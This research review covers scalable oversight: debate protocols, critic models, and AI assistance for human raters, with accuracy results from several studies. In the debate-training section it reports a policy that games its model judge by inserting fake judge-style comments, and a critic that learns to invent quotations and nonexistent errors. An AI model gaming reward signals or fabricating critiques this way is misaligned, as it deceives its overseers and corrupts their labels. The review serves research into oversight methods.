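In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people judge debates of one or two turns about reading passages, and the debates did not make the judges significantly more accurate. Later experiments gave the debaters a story that the judge could not see and let them quote from it. In that setting, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when skilled people did the debating, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between models improved judges' accuracy,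 and that the gains grew when the debaters' arguments were selected for persuasiveness. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) showed that training the debaters could also make debates more informative to the judge.

Judges in these experiments began near chance because they had not read the story. Debate may have helped mainly by showing them the relevant passage, which is a different problem from helping them understand a program they can already see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* extended the tests in 2024 to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees everything. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

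### People judging debates between models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people without hiding a text from them. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of competing claims about ten technical subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the first claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it only paid for research into them and lost interest. Experts did not check the claims, so a few of the gold labels may be wrong.

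Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of at most 100 words. Each participant picked a claim, read one debate, and picked again. In one group, the second question was about a different claim on the same subject. Two other groups then discussed the debate, either with other people or with two language models. The table gives accuracy before and after reading, and the discussion results come later.

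| What people read | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it probably overstates the effect of debate. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. This group happened to start below chance, so more people could switch to the right answer than away from it. If all 92 had guessed at random after the debate, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The final 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so taken alone it isn't clearly better than guessing.

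The case is stronger with two of the other groups included, who also answered the same question again after reading a debate. Across all three groups, roughly 320 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%, which is clearly above chance. Debate seems to have helped people who could not tell which claim was true do slightly better than guessing. It is less certain that debate beat consultancy, since only about 80 people read a consultancy and the 10-point gap could be luck.

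*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a related study on COVID-19 and climate change with mainstream and sceptical judges. Carro and colleagues note that people's accuracy rose less in that study, but it had also started higher.

### Whether 58% accuracy is enough to train on

By the (2a − 1)² rule, about 43 labels at 57.6% accuracy carry as much information as one perfect label.

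But the effect on a trained policy need not be tiny. If judges choose the better response 57.6% of the time and nothing else influences them, the best reward margin is log(0.576 / 0.424), or 0.31. With the penalty strength of 0.25 from the earlier worked example, training multiplies the odds of a correct response by 3.4. That would raise a policy's accuracy from 1% to about 3%, or from 50% to 77%.

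This works only if the other 42% of verdicts follow no consistent pattern. If judges also side with the more assertive debater 57.6% of the time, training multiplies the odds of an assertive response by 3.4 as well. Debate partly protects against this because the same model writes both sides under the same word limit, so the two sides differ less in length and polish than two arbitrary responses would. That protection may not last once training rewards the debaters for winning.

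Judges' confidence could help a developer choose which verdicts to use. Among people who read a debate on the question they answered, accuracy was 61% overall, 74% for those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100, and 75% for those who rated it at least 85, who made up 28% of the total. Twenty-eight labels at 75% accuracy are worth about seven perfect ones, while 100 labels at 61% are worth about five if the developer counts them all equally. So discarding the less confident verdicts could leave more usable signal. Confidence after a consultancy would be a much worse guide, since consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

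### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also regrouped the individual verdicts to simulate several people judging each debate. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after, the best result for people in the study. Both gains are significant, but they shouldn't count as new evidence that debate works because they come from the same judgements as the individual results.

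Voting did about as well as one would expect if errors were independent. In that case, a majority vote among three people who are each right 59% of the time would be right 63% of the time, and a vote among nine would be right 71% of the time. Voting doesn't create information, though. One verdict at 65.3% accuracy carries about as much information as four at 57.6%, but it takes at least three people to produce.

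Conversation did not reliably improve people's accuracy. Accuracy was 63.0% before groups discussed the debate and 62.2% after. When each person talked with two language models that defended opposite claims, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

With language models as judges, panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, and the accuracy of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give way. In panels of three copies that were allowed to end in disagreement, judges that had been right gave way more often than those that had been wrong (26% against 18%). Discussion clearly helped only in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, where accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. One would expect this because copies of one model make the same mistakes, so another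 copy adds hardly any information.

### When the judge is a language model

Training would need far more verdicts than people can supply, so most plans for debate use a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from debate for such judges. Many of the models could already answer the questions correctly before reading a debate. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before and 90% after. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of three other large models changed by about 3 points or less. Gemma 3, an open model with only 4 billion parameters, fell from 72% to 48%.

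The researchers told half of the model judges to hold a true general belief about the subject and half to hold a false one, so that the judges would start near 50%. GPT-4o then improved from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change.

Unlike raters who can't tell which answer is right, these judges averaged near 50% only because some were told to hold the true belief and others the false one. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the true belief were right 91% of the time and copies with the false one 13%, and debate widened the gap, to 93% and 8%. The prompt told judges to answer from their assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its false belief may just have been following instructions.

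Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. They also suspect that the debaters should be only moderately more capable than the judge, because a judge of equal ability learns little from them and a far weaker one can't follow the arguments. The human judges don't fit this explanation well. They were probably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 on these subjects than the model judges were, yet debate still helped them.

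Other results also suggest that the judge's ability matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), generally more capable judges did better at judging debates about common misconceptions. More capable debaters did no better, presumably because each faced an equally capable opponent. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did about 6 points better with this method than with debate, while the two stronger judges did about 3 or 4 points worse. A weak judge may find an agreed chain of steps easier to check than two clever opposing cases. But advisers who are rewarded for approval could also agree on whatever the judge is likely to accept.

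### A critic that knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, studies a format closer to checking a program. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Nothing is hidden from the judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A later version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics.

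The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers given that label that should have it) and recall (the share of answers that should have the label that were given it). A judge who guesses each label equally often scores around 0.5.

| Task | Debater and judge | Full debate | Solution and first critique | Open consultancy | Solution only |
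|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
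| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Debate beat consultancy clearly in five of the eight rows. In one of those, gpt-oss on mathematics, the last column shows that the judge did just as well when it read only the solution. Hearing the proposer defend itself had made the judge worse, and adding the critic only brought it back to that level. The gains on logic and on code with the larger Qwen models are more convincing, since debate beat both baselines by 14 points or more. The code result depends partly on the judge's prompt, since a simpler one cut the gain over consultancy from 14 points to 7.

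In the paper's three successful cases, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to repeat the error.

Elasky and colleagues attribute debate's success to critics that were better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Debate made no difference on code with gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen models, where critic and judge were about equally good at this. In every pair, the strong model could check answers better than it could produce them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help. The paper tested only five pairs, and the researchers found the condition by looking at the results, so it is a good hypothesis but still unconfirmed.

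The judge also has to check what the critic writes. The researchers read samples of correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had worked through the solution itself. In the successful pairs, it did so in 78 to 100% of cases. With gpt-oss on code, it did so in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one, because it relied on the critic's opinion instead.

Rebuttals barely changed the judge's labels. In the successful pairs, full debates and single critiques led to the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time, so whatever the judge gained came almost entirely from one independent opinion.

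Such a judge does much worse when its critic is wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss the figures were 90.3% and 56.4%, and for the smaller Qwen models 77.5% and 52.2%. Some of the drop must come from difficulty, since critics make their mistakes on harder problems. But the larger Qwen judge had worked through the solution in 98% of the correct verdicts reviewed on code, so visible checking may give little protection against a mistaken critic. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly rubber-stamping what the critics say.

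A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours debate, because judges score higher when they use both labels about equally, and consultancy makes them say "correct" too often. On a balanced set, a judge guessing at random scores 0.50 if it says "correct" half the time and 0.40 if it says so 90% of the time. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the measure has this property and calculated the size of its effect. On code, the larger Qwen judge said "correct" 79% of the time after debates and 86% after consultancy. Guessing at those rates would produce a gap of one point, but the measured gap was 14 points.

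They also reported Youden's J, the rate at which a judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A judge who guesses has an expected J of zero, whichever label they prefer. J rose significantly in all five successful cases. It is the best of these measures for training purposes, because in Rad and colleagues' analysis the same difference determines how a policy learns from an unreliable checker. Plain accuracy also rose, by 11 points on both logic pairs, 8 on code, and 5 and 2.5 on mathematics. The reply largely answers the objection, although the smallest accuracy gain is much smaller than the 15-point gain in macro-F1 for the same pair.

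The commenter's other complaint is harder to answer. A critic that may freely agree with the proposer is not an opponent, and the setup resembles a grader with an assistant. Nothing here tests whether competition makes lying unprofitable. The judges were also language models that began above chance, with scores between 0.62 and 0.79 from reading the solution alone. For raters who really are at 50%, the first condition would be easy to meet, because any critic with some ability knows more than they do. Checking the critic's claims would be the hard part. (Showing a rater arguments for both answers is one possible remedy.)

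### Training against a judge

A protocol that gives good labels for a model's current answers may fail once the model trains to win approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judge supplies the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems were competition mathematics with known answers, but the researchers used the answers only for measurement.

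In the baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The policy's reward, r, is the share of votes that the answer is correct. In the debate version, a critic writes a short critique of the solution before the vote and receives a reward of 1 − r. The same policy plays both roles and learns from both, so the critic improves along with the solver. In either role, the policy can reason privately before it writes.

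Without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. The policy learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it increasingly repeated the policy's steps instead of checking them.

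With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6%, and a policy trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, a gain of about 2 percentage points. The researchers put more weight on accuracy staying high, because without true answers nobody can tell when to stop training, and the baseline policy gets worse the longer it trains.

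When the judge chose between two solutions, as in ordinary preference training, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. Fixed critics did not help either, and debate worked only when the critic trained alongside the solver.

The judge in the main experiment was well above chance, solving about two thirds of the problems by itself. Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker version, with no private reasoning and replies limited to fewer than fifty words. The policy exploited this judge sooner. One critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it more, bringing accuracy close to that of the stronger judge with a single critique. Rebuttals therefore helped in training, at least with a weak judge, although they were useless for labelling in Elasky and colleagues'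 tests.

However, the critic was dishonest. It learned to pick at ambiguities in the problem statement, and it stopped conceding that solutions were right even when instructed to confirm them. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and claimed errors that weren't there. In the earliest experiments, which had no length limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because their length swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training without such limits. The drawback of the limits is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

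In a separate test, a critic was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, as determined by the known answers. The critic learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions well. Debate requires a model both to know the right answer and to get a weak judge to accept it, and these are separate skills.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker model judge. The solver's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but exploitation got worse during training, with the critic winning through spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used smaller models and easier problems, most of which their solver could already do, and they limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues' own runs without word limits failed in much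 the same way, so the word limits may explain as much of the difference in results as the models do.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the solver learns from the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If a critic persuades the judge to accept only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the judge makes many mistakes but still accepts right solutions more often. If the critic lowers both rates to 5%, the solver has no signal to learn from. A developer who can't measure correctness would not anticipate this, since the judge rejects most solutions in either case.

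None of these training experiments used human judges. The judges were also already skilled at the task, so the results are about maintaining a judge's skill. No one has tested whether debate training can move the policy in the right direction when the judge starts at chance.

### Arguments too long to check

The calendar debate ended well because one test settled it, but some disputes have no such test. Suppose a debater argues that a large program never loses a booking and supports this with 100 claims about its parts. Every claim looks plausible, but one is false, and finding the false one would take more computation than the opponent has. The opponent may be quite sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show where the argument fails. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it violates the assumption that falsehoods are easy to expose. *Debate Helps Supervise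 Unreliable Experts* raises the related possibility that the best arguments on both sides are too complex for the judge and the debate ends in stalemate.

The experiments so far have mostly used free-form arguments, the format studied in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026). Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a more structured alternative, prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives a probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover may then challenge a probability as wrong, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim.

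If the estimator gives each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 37%. The dishonest prover can therefore no longer win just by hiding the flaw from everyone. To defend its conclusion, it has to show that particular claims are more than 99% likely to be true, which is hard if it can't tell which one is false either.

But an honest prover with a sound 100-step argument faces the same 37%. It has to show that the estimates are too low, and the difference between 99% and 100% on any single step may be too small to demonstrate. The guarantee therefore needs a stability assumption, roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*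 (2026) summarises the result. Long programs fit the assumption poorly, because one wrong line in three hundred can lose a booking.

The protocol has had little practical testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to debate under it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

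## Whether AI assistance makes raters more accurate on hard items

Debate needs two models that argue against each other. A simpler approach is to give each rater one AI assistant, which could help with the calendar programs in several ways:

- A critique names a fault, such as the booking that disappears when two bookings end at the same minute.
- Retrieved evidence is material the rater can inspect, such as the manual page for a date function, without the assistant's own verdict.
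- Candidate answers are several possible verdicts, each with a short reason.
- Subtasks break the job into smaller questions, such as how the program sorts bookings. The assistant answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to the rater.

Developers can also use routing, which sends each item to either a person or a model depending on how confident the model is.

Early work focused on critiques. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found more flaws. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

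### Accuracy where the assistant is wrong

If a rater and an assistant together do no better than the assistant, the rater may only be repeating its verdicts. Average accuracy can hide this. Let s be the share of items that the assistant gets right, q₁ the raters' accuracy on those items, and q₀ their accuracy on the items it gets wrong. Then

accuracy = s × q₁ + (1 − s) × q₀

Suppose the assistant is right on 75% of pairs of programs, and raters without help guess. Their accuracy is then 50% both when the assistant is right (q₁) and when it is wrong (q₀). If they start accepting every verdict the assistant gives, q₁ rises to 100%, q₀ falls to zero, and average accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. Deferring is sensible for raters who can't tell which program is sound, because the assistant is usually right. But their labels are then copies of the assistant's verdicts, which the developer could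 have collected without paying raters.

The main test is therefore whether assistance raises q₀, or at least does not lower it. Researchers call it over-reliance when people with an assistant do worse than people without one on the items the assistant gets wrong.

### Fact-checking with a search assistant

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked raters whether single sentences from a chatbot's responses were factually accurate. They had gold labels from high-quality raters for 1,918 sentences. Their AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence.

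The assistant was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working without it and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the assistant's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. That is only 1.6 points better than the assistant alone, because people judged just 15% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to score it, which may slightly inflate the result.

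They then tested whether the assistant could help people on those 280 sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than the people were. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output. The table gives individual accuracy.

| What raters saw | Where the assistant was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
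| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | significantly worse than with no help |

Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts gained the most accuracy when it was right and lost the most when it was wrong, so their average accuracy did not improve significantly. Only the search results with quoted evidence raised average accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. The difference between 64.0% and 61.5% could be chance, so this help avoided over-reliance but may not have made raters better at catching the assistant's mistakes. Showing two opposing sets of arguments, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt. These arguments were twice as long as any other form of help, and raters may have ignored them.

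Evidence probably worked better because its value doesn't depend on the assistant's conclusion. A quotation from a web page can settle a claim even if the assistant misread it. For the calendar programs, the equivalent would be an input on which the rater can run the program, rather than the assistant's opinion that the program looks sound.

In a further run, Jain and colleagues collected enough evidence-assisted verdicts to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole combination from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, they had opened this run to people who had taken part before, and fact-checkers improve with practice. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing with these practised, unassisted raters reached 90.3%, so practice may account for half or more of that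 rise.

The benefit of evidence had also disappeared by that later round. Raters who saw the assistant's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence were less accurate on the 280 sentences than raters with no assistance. This suggests that help suited to novices can hinder people who have learned the task.

These raters performed above chance without help, answering correctly 61.5% of the time even on items the assistant got wrong. Most of them could presumably understand a quotation from a web page once they had it. A rater judging code they can't follow may not know how to use the evidence.

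### Candidate answers and subtasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of harder and more varied judgements. Its 416 raters judged 3,957 items from eight datasets, deciding, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's verdict.

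Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%. Human judgement is therefore valuable even though the committees were less accurate than the model.

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with short reasons but without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the item into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit.

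| Committee accuracy | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Average accuracy barely changed, but the committees corrected far fewer of the model's errors, so their own mistakes became more like the model's. The share of the committees' mistakes that fell on items Sonnet also got wrong rose from 59% without help to 72% with candidate answers. For Gemini and subtasks, the share rose from 62% to 81%.

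Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time on the preference items. Raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so either its reasons for the wrong answer must have been more convincing, or that answer must have looked better anyway.

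Subtasks are meant to leave people the parts the model can't do, but on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Subtasks can also miss the purpose of the original task. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which subtasks helped with factual questions but failed completely at detecting deception, because they covered what a conversation was about and not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

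One preference item shows how subtasks can lead a rater to a conclusion. A user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and the two replies made the same four points. One ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three unassisted raters. For the assisted raters, Gemini had already filled in that the prompt mentioned no movie, that the reference was irrelevant and that the other reply was better. All three assisted raters chose that other reply. The movie may well have come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the raters nor Gemini could see. The assisted raters' reasoning wasn't necessarily bad, but they adopted a judgment that Gemini had made without that context.

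Of the eight datasets, the preference items most resemble the comparisons used in preference training. On the 412 test items, committees chose the user's preferred reply 46.1% of the time unassisted, 50.2% with candidate answers, and 44.7% with subtasks. None of these rates is clearly above chance. The gold label is one user's taste, and the missing context made it harder to guess, so these results are weak evidence about whether raters can spot factual errors.

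Assistance did help on some tasks. Both forms raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about when it is right to treat groups differently. But candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on questions that call for a web search. Sonnet wrote those candidates without a search tool, so they were probably plausible guesses, shown to people who could otherwise have looked up the answer.

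Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the assisted and unassisted groups may have differed in other ways. They also classified items by the answer the model gave on its own, which could differ from the advice a rater saw. Still, weaker raters should do worse on every kind of item, and the assisted groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as they would if raters deferred to the model.

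Small details of data collection can also make assistance appear to help. Shi and colleagues found that their software had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers on cultural questions because of formatting, but almost none of those given with subtasks. Before they fixed the problem, this difference accounted for most of the apparent gain from subtasks on those questions.

### Routing by confidence

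Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination by its test results, routing did 0.3 points worse on average than always using either the people or the model, whichever was more accurate.

Routing fails when the model is confidently wrong. On unsafe tasks for the household robot, people were right on 39 items where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule sends an item to people only if they are more confident than the model, so it kept Sonnet's answer every time.

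Sonnet's low confidence did not reliably indicate that people would do better, either. Among cultural questions where Sonnet's five answers were split and only Sonnet or the people were right, the people were right in 33 cases and Sonnet in 17. On reasoning puzzles, the people were right in 11 such cases and Sonnet in 17. Whoever wrote the rule would have needed to know in advance which tasks people are good at.

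Assistance may make routing worse by raising people's confidence. Raters with subtasks reported more confidence than those without, so the routing rule selected their answers more often. The combination was 0.5 points less accurate with assisted raters than with unassisted ones, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

### Why the two studies reached different results

Jain worked on both studies. In the DeepMind study too, raters did worse on items the assistant got wrong when they saw its reasoning and verdicts. Shi and colleagues tested only help that reveals the model's conclusions, as candidates or as answers to subtasks, so they did not measure the effect of showing evidence alone. Their assistants also had no search tool, so they could not offer outside material.

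The studies also measured help on different items. Jain and colleagues looked at sentences on which the assistant was unsure, where people already did better than it did. Shi and colleagues included every item, and many of the model's errors were confident. A confident error is likely to come with a persuasive explanation, and people may most need to resist the assistant in these cases.

Whether routing helps seems to depend mostly on the task. The DeepMind assistant handled a single task, and its confidence, measured over 50 runs, predicted its accuracy well. Shi and colleagues fitted their routing rules across several tasks and measured confidence from at most five answers. On their web-search questions, which were most like DeepMind's task, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy from 81.2% to as much as 86.2%, but routing between Sonnet and people who had seen its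 candidate answers lowered accuracy.

A developer could therefore expect evidence and routing to help raters check facts they can find with a search. Neither study gives much reason to expect similar help with finding a subtle bug in a long program.

### Raters who begin near 50%

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose questions that people could barely answer without help. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and participants knew that the assistant was usually but not always right.

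In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The researchers arranged the questions so that the assistant's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the assistant gave.

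On the questions that the assistant got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the assistant supported the right answer in the conversation, although it had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. In another 40, participants noticed that the assistant contradicted itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions will not work on a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives competently.

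Before the conversation, half of the participants also read an argument by the assistant for each of the two answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they moved less towards the assistant's answer and were significantly more accurate when that answer was wrong, without a matching loss when it was right. If the whole four-point gap came from the quarter of questions that the assistant got wrong, the benefit on those questions was about 16 points.

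This is the most encouraging result for raters near chance, but it needs to be replicated, because Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis and each participant faced only one question on which the assistant was wrong. The opposing arguments in the DeepMind study did not produce this benefit, possibly because the raters could only read them, while participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment could question the assistant about the arguments.

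In the second experiment, people had more time and could search the web. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

Participants were no more accurate with the research questions (73%) than without them (74%). In the first wave, participants with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a second wave, in which the researchers paid a bonus for each correct answer. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Participants may therefore have spent much of their time on unhelpful suggestions.

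More worryingly, doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, quotes participants' explanations. Many had taken the absence of contrary evidence as support. One, unable to follow a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Looking things up therefore isn't enough to protect people who already expect the assistant to be right, which may be why seeing evidence without a verdict helped the DeepMind raters.

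Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as those who had help, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants, and two scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people this may not mean much, but it is consistent with the same answers moving everyone's score towards GPT-4's, including the scores of people who could have done better than GPT-4.

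### Earlier results that looked better

An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had more favourable results. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people alone or the model alone. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found a different pattern on MMLU, a set of exam-style factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. They were also less accurate when they restarted the conversation, one of the recommended ways to cross-examine the model. The pattern held in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

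People may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. This can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone detecting an error. For example, someone who knows 40% of the answers, and otherwise accepts the answers of a model that is right 60% of the time, scores 76%. But this strategy provides no check on the questions the person can't answer, and it gains less as models become able to answer everything the person can.

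The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People also ask more when a question is hard, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if asking helped. The pattern also did not appear on the experiment's other task, answering questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, so something else must explain the gains there.

### What assisted labels would teach

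Suppose raters who can't compare the calendar programs get an assistant that is right on 75% of pairs, and they follow it 90% of the time. Their accuracy rises from 50% to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. By the (2a − 1)² rule, the information in each label rises from zero to 16% of that in a perfect label.

The margin a reward model learns depends on how the assistant's errors are distributed. If they follow no pattern, the best margin is log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85 in favour of the sound program on every pair, compared with zero for unassisted raters. If the assistant instead misses every fault involving the timing of bookings and catches all the others, a reward model that can recognise timing faults learns a margin of 2.20 in favour of the flawed program on pairs with those faults, and 2.20 in favour of the sound program on the rest. Assistance makes the reward model worse on timing faults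 because raters now share the assistant's error instead of choosing at random.

Because the raters share the error, their agreement and any extra votes would only make these labels look more reliable. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal the error either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this last point about raters under prolonged strain.

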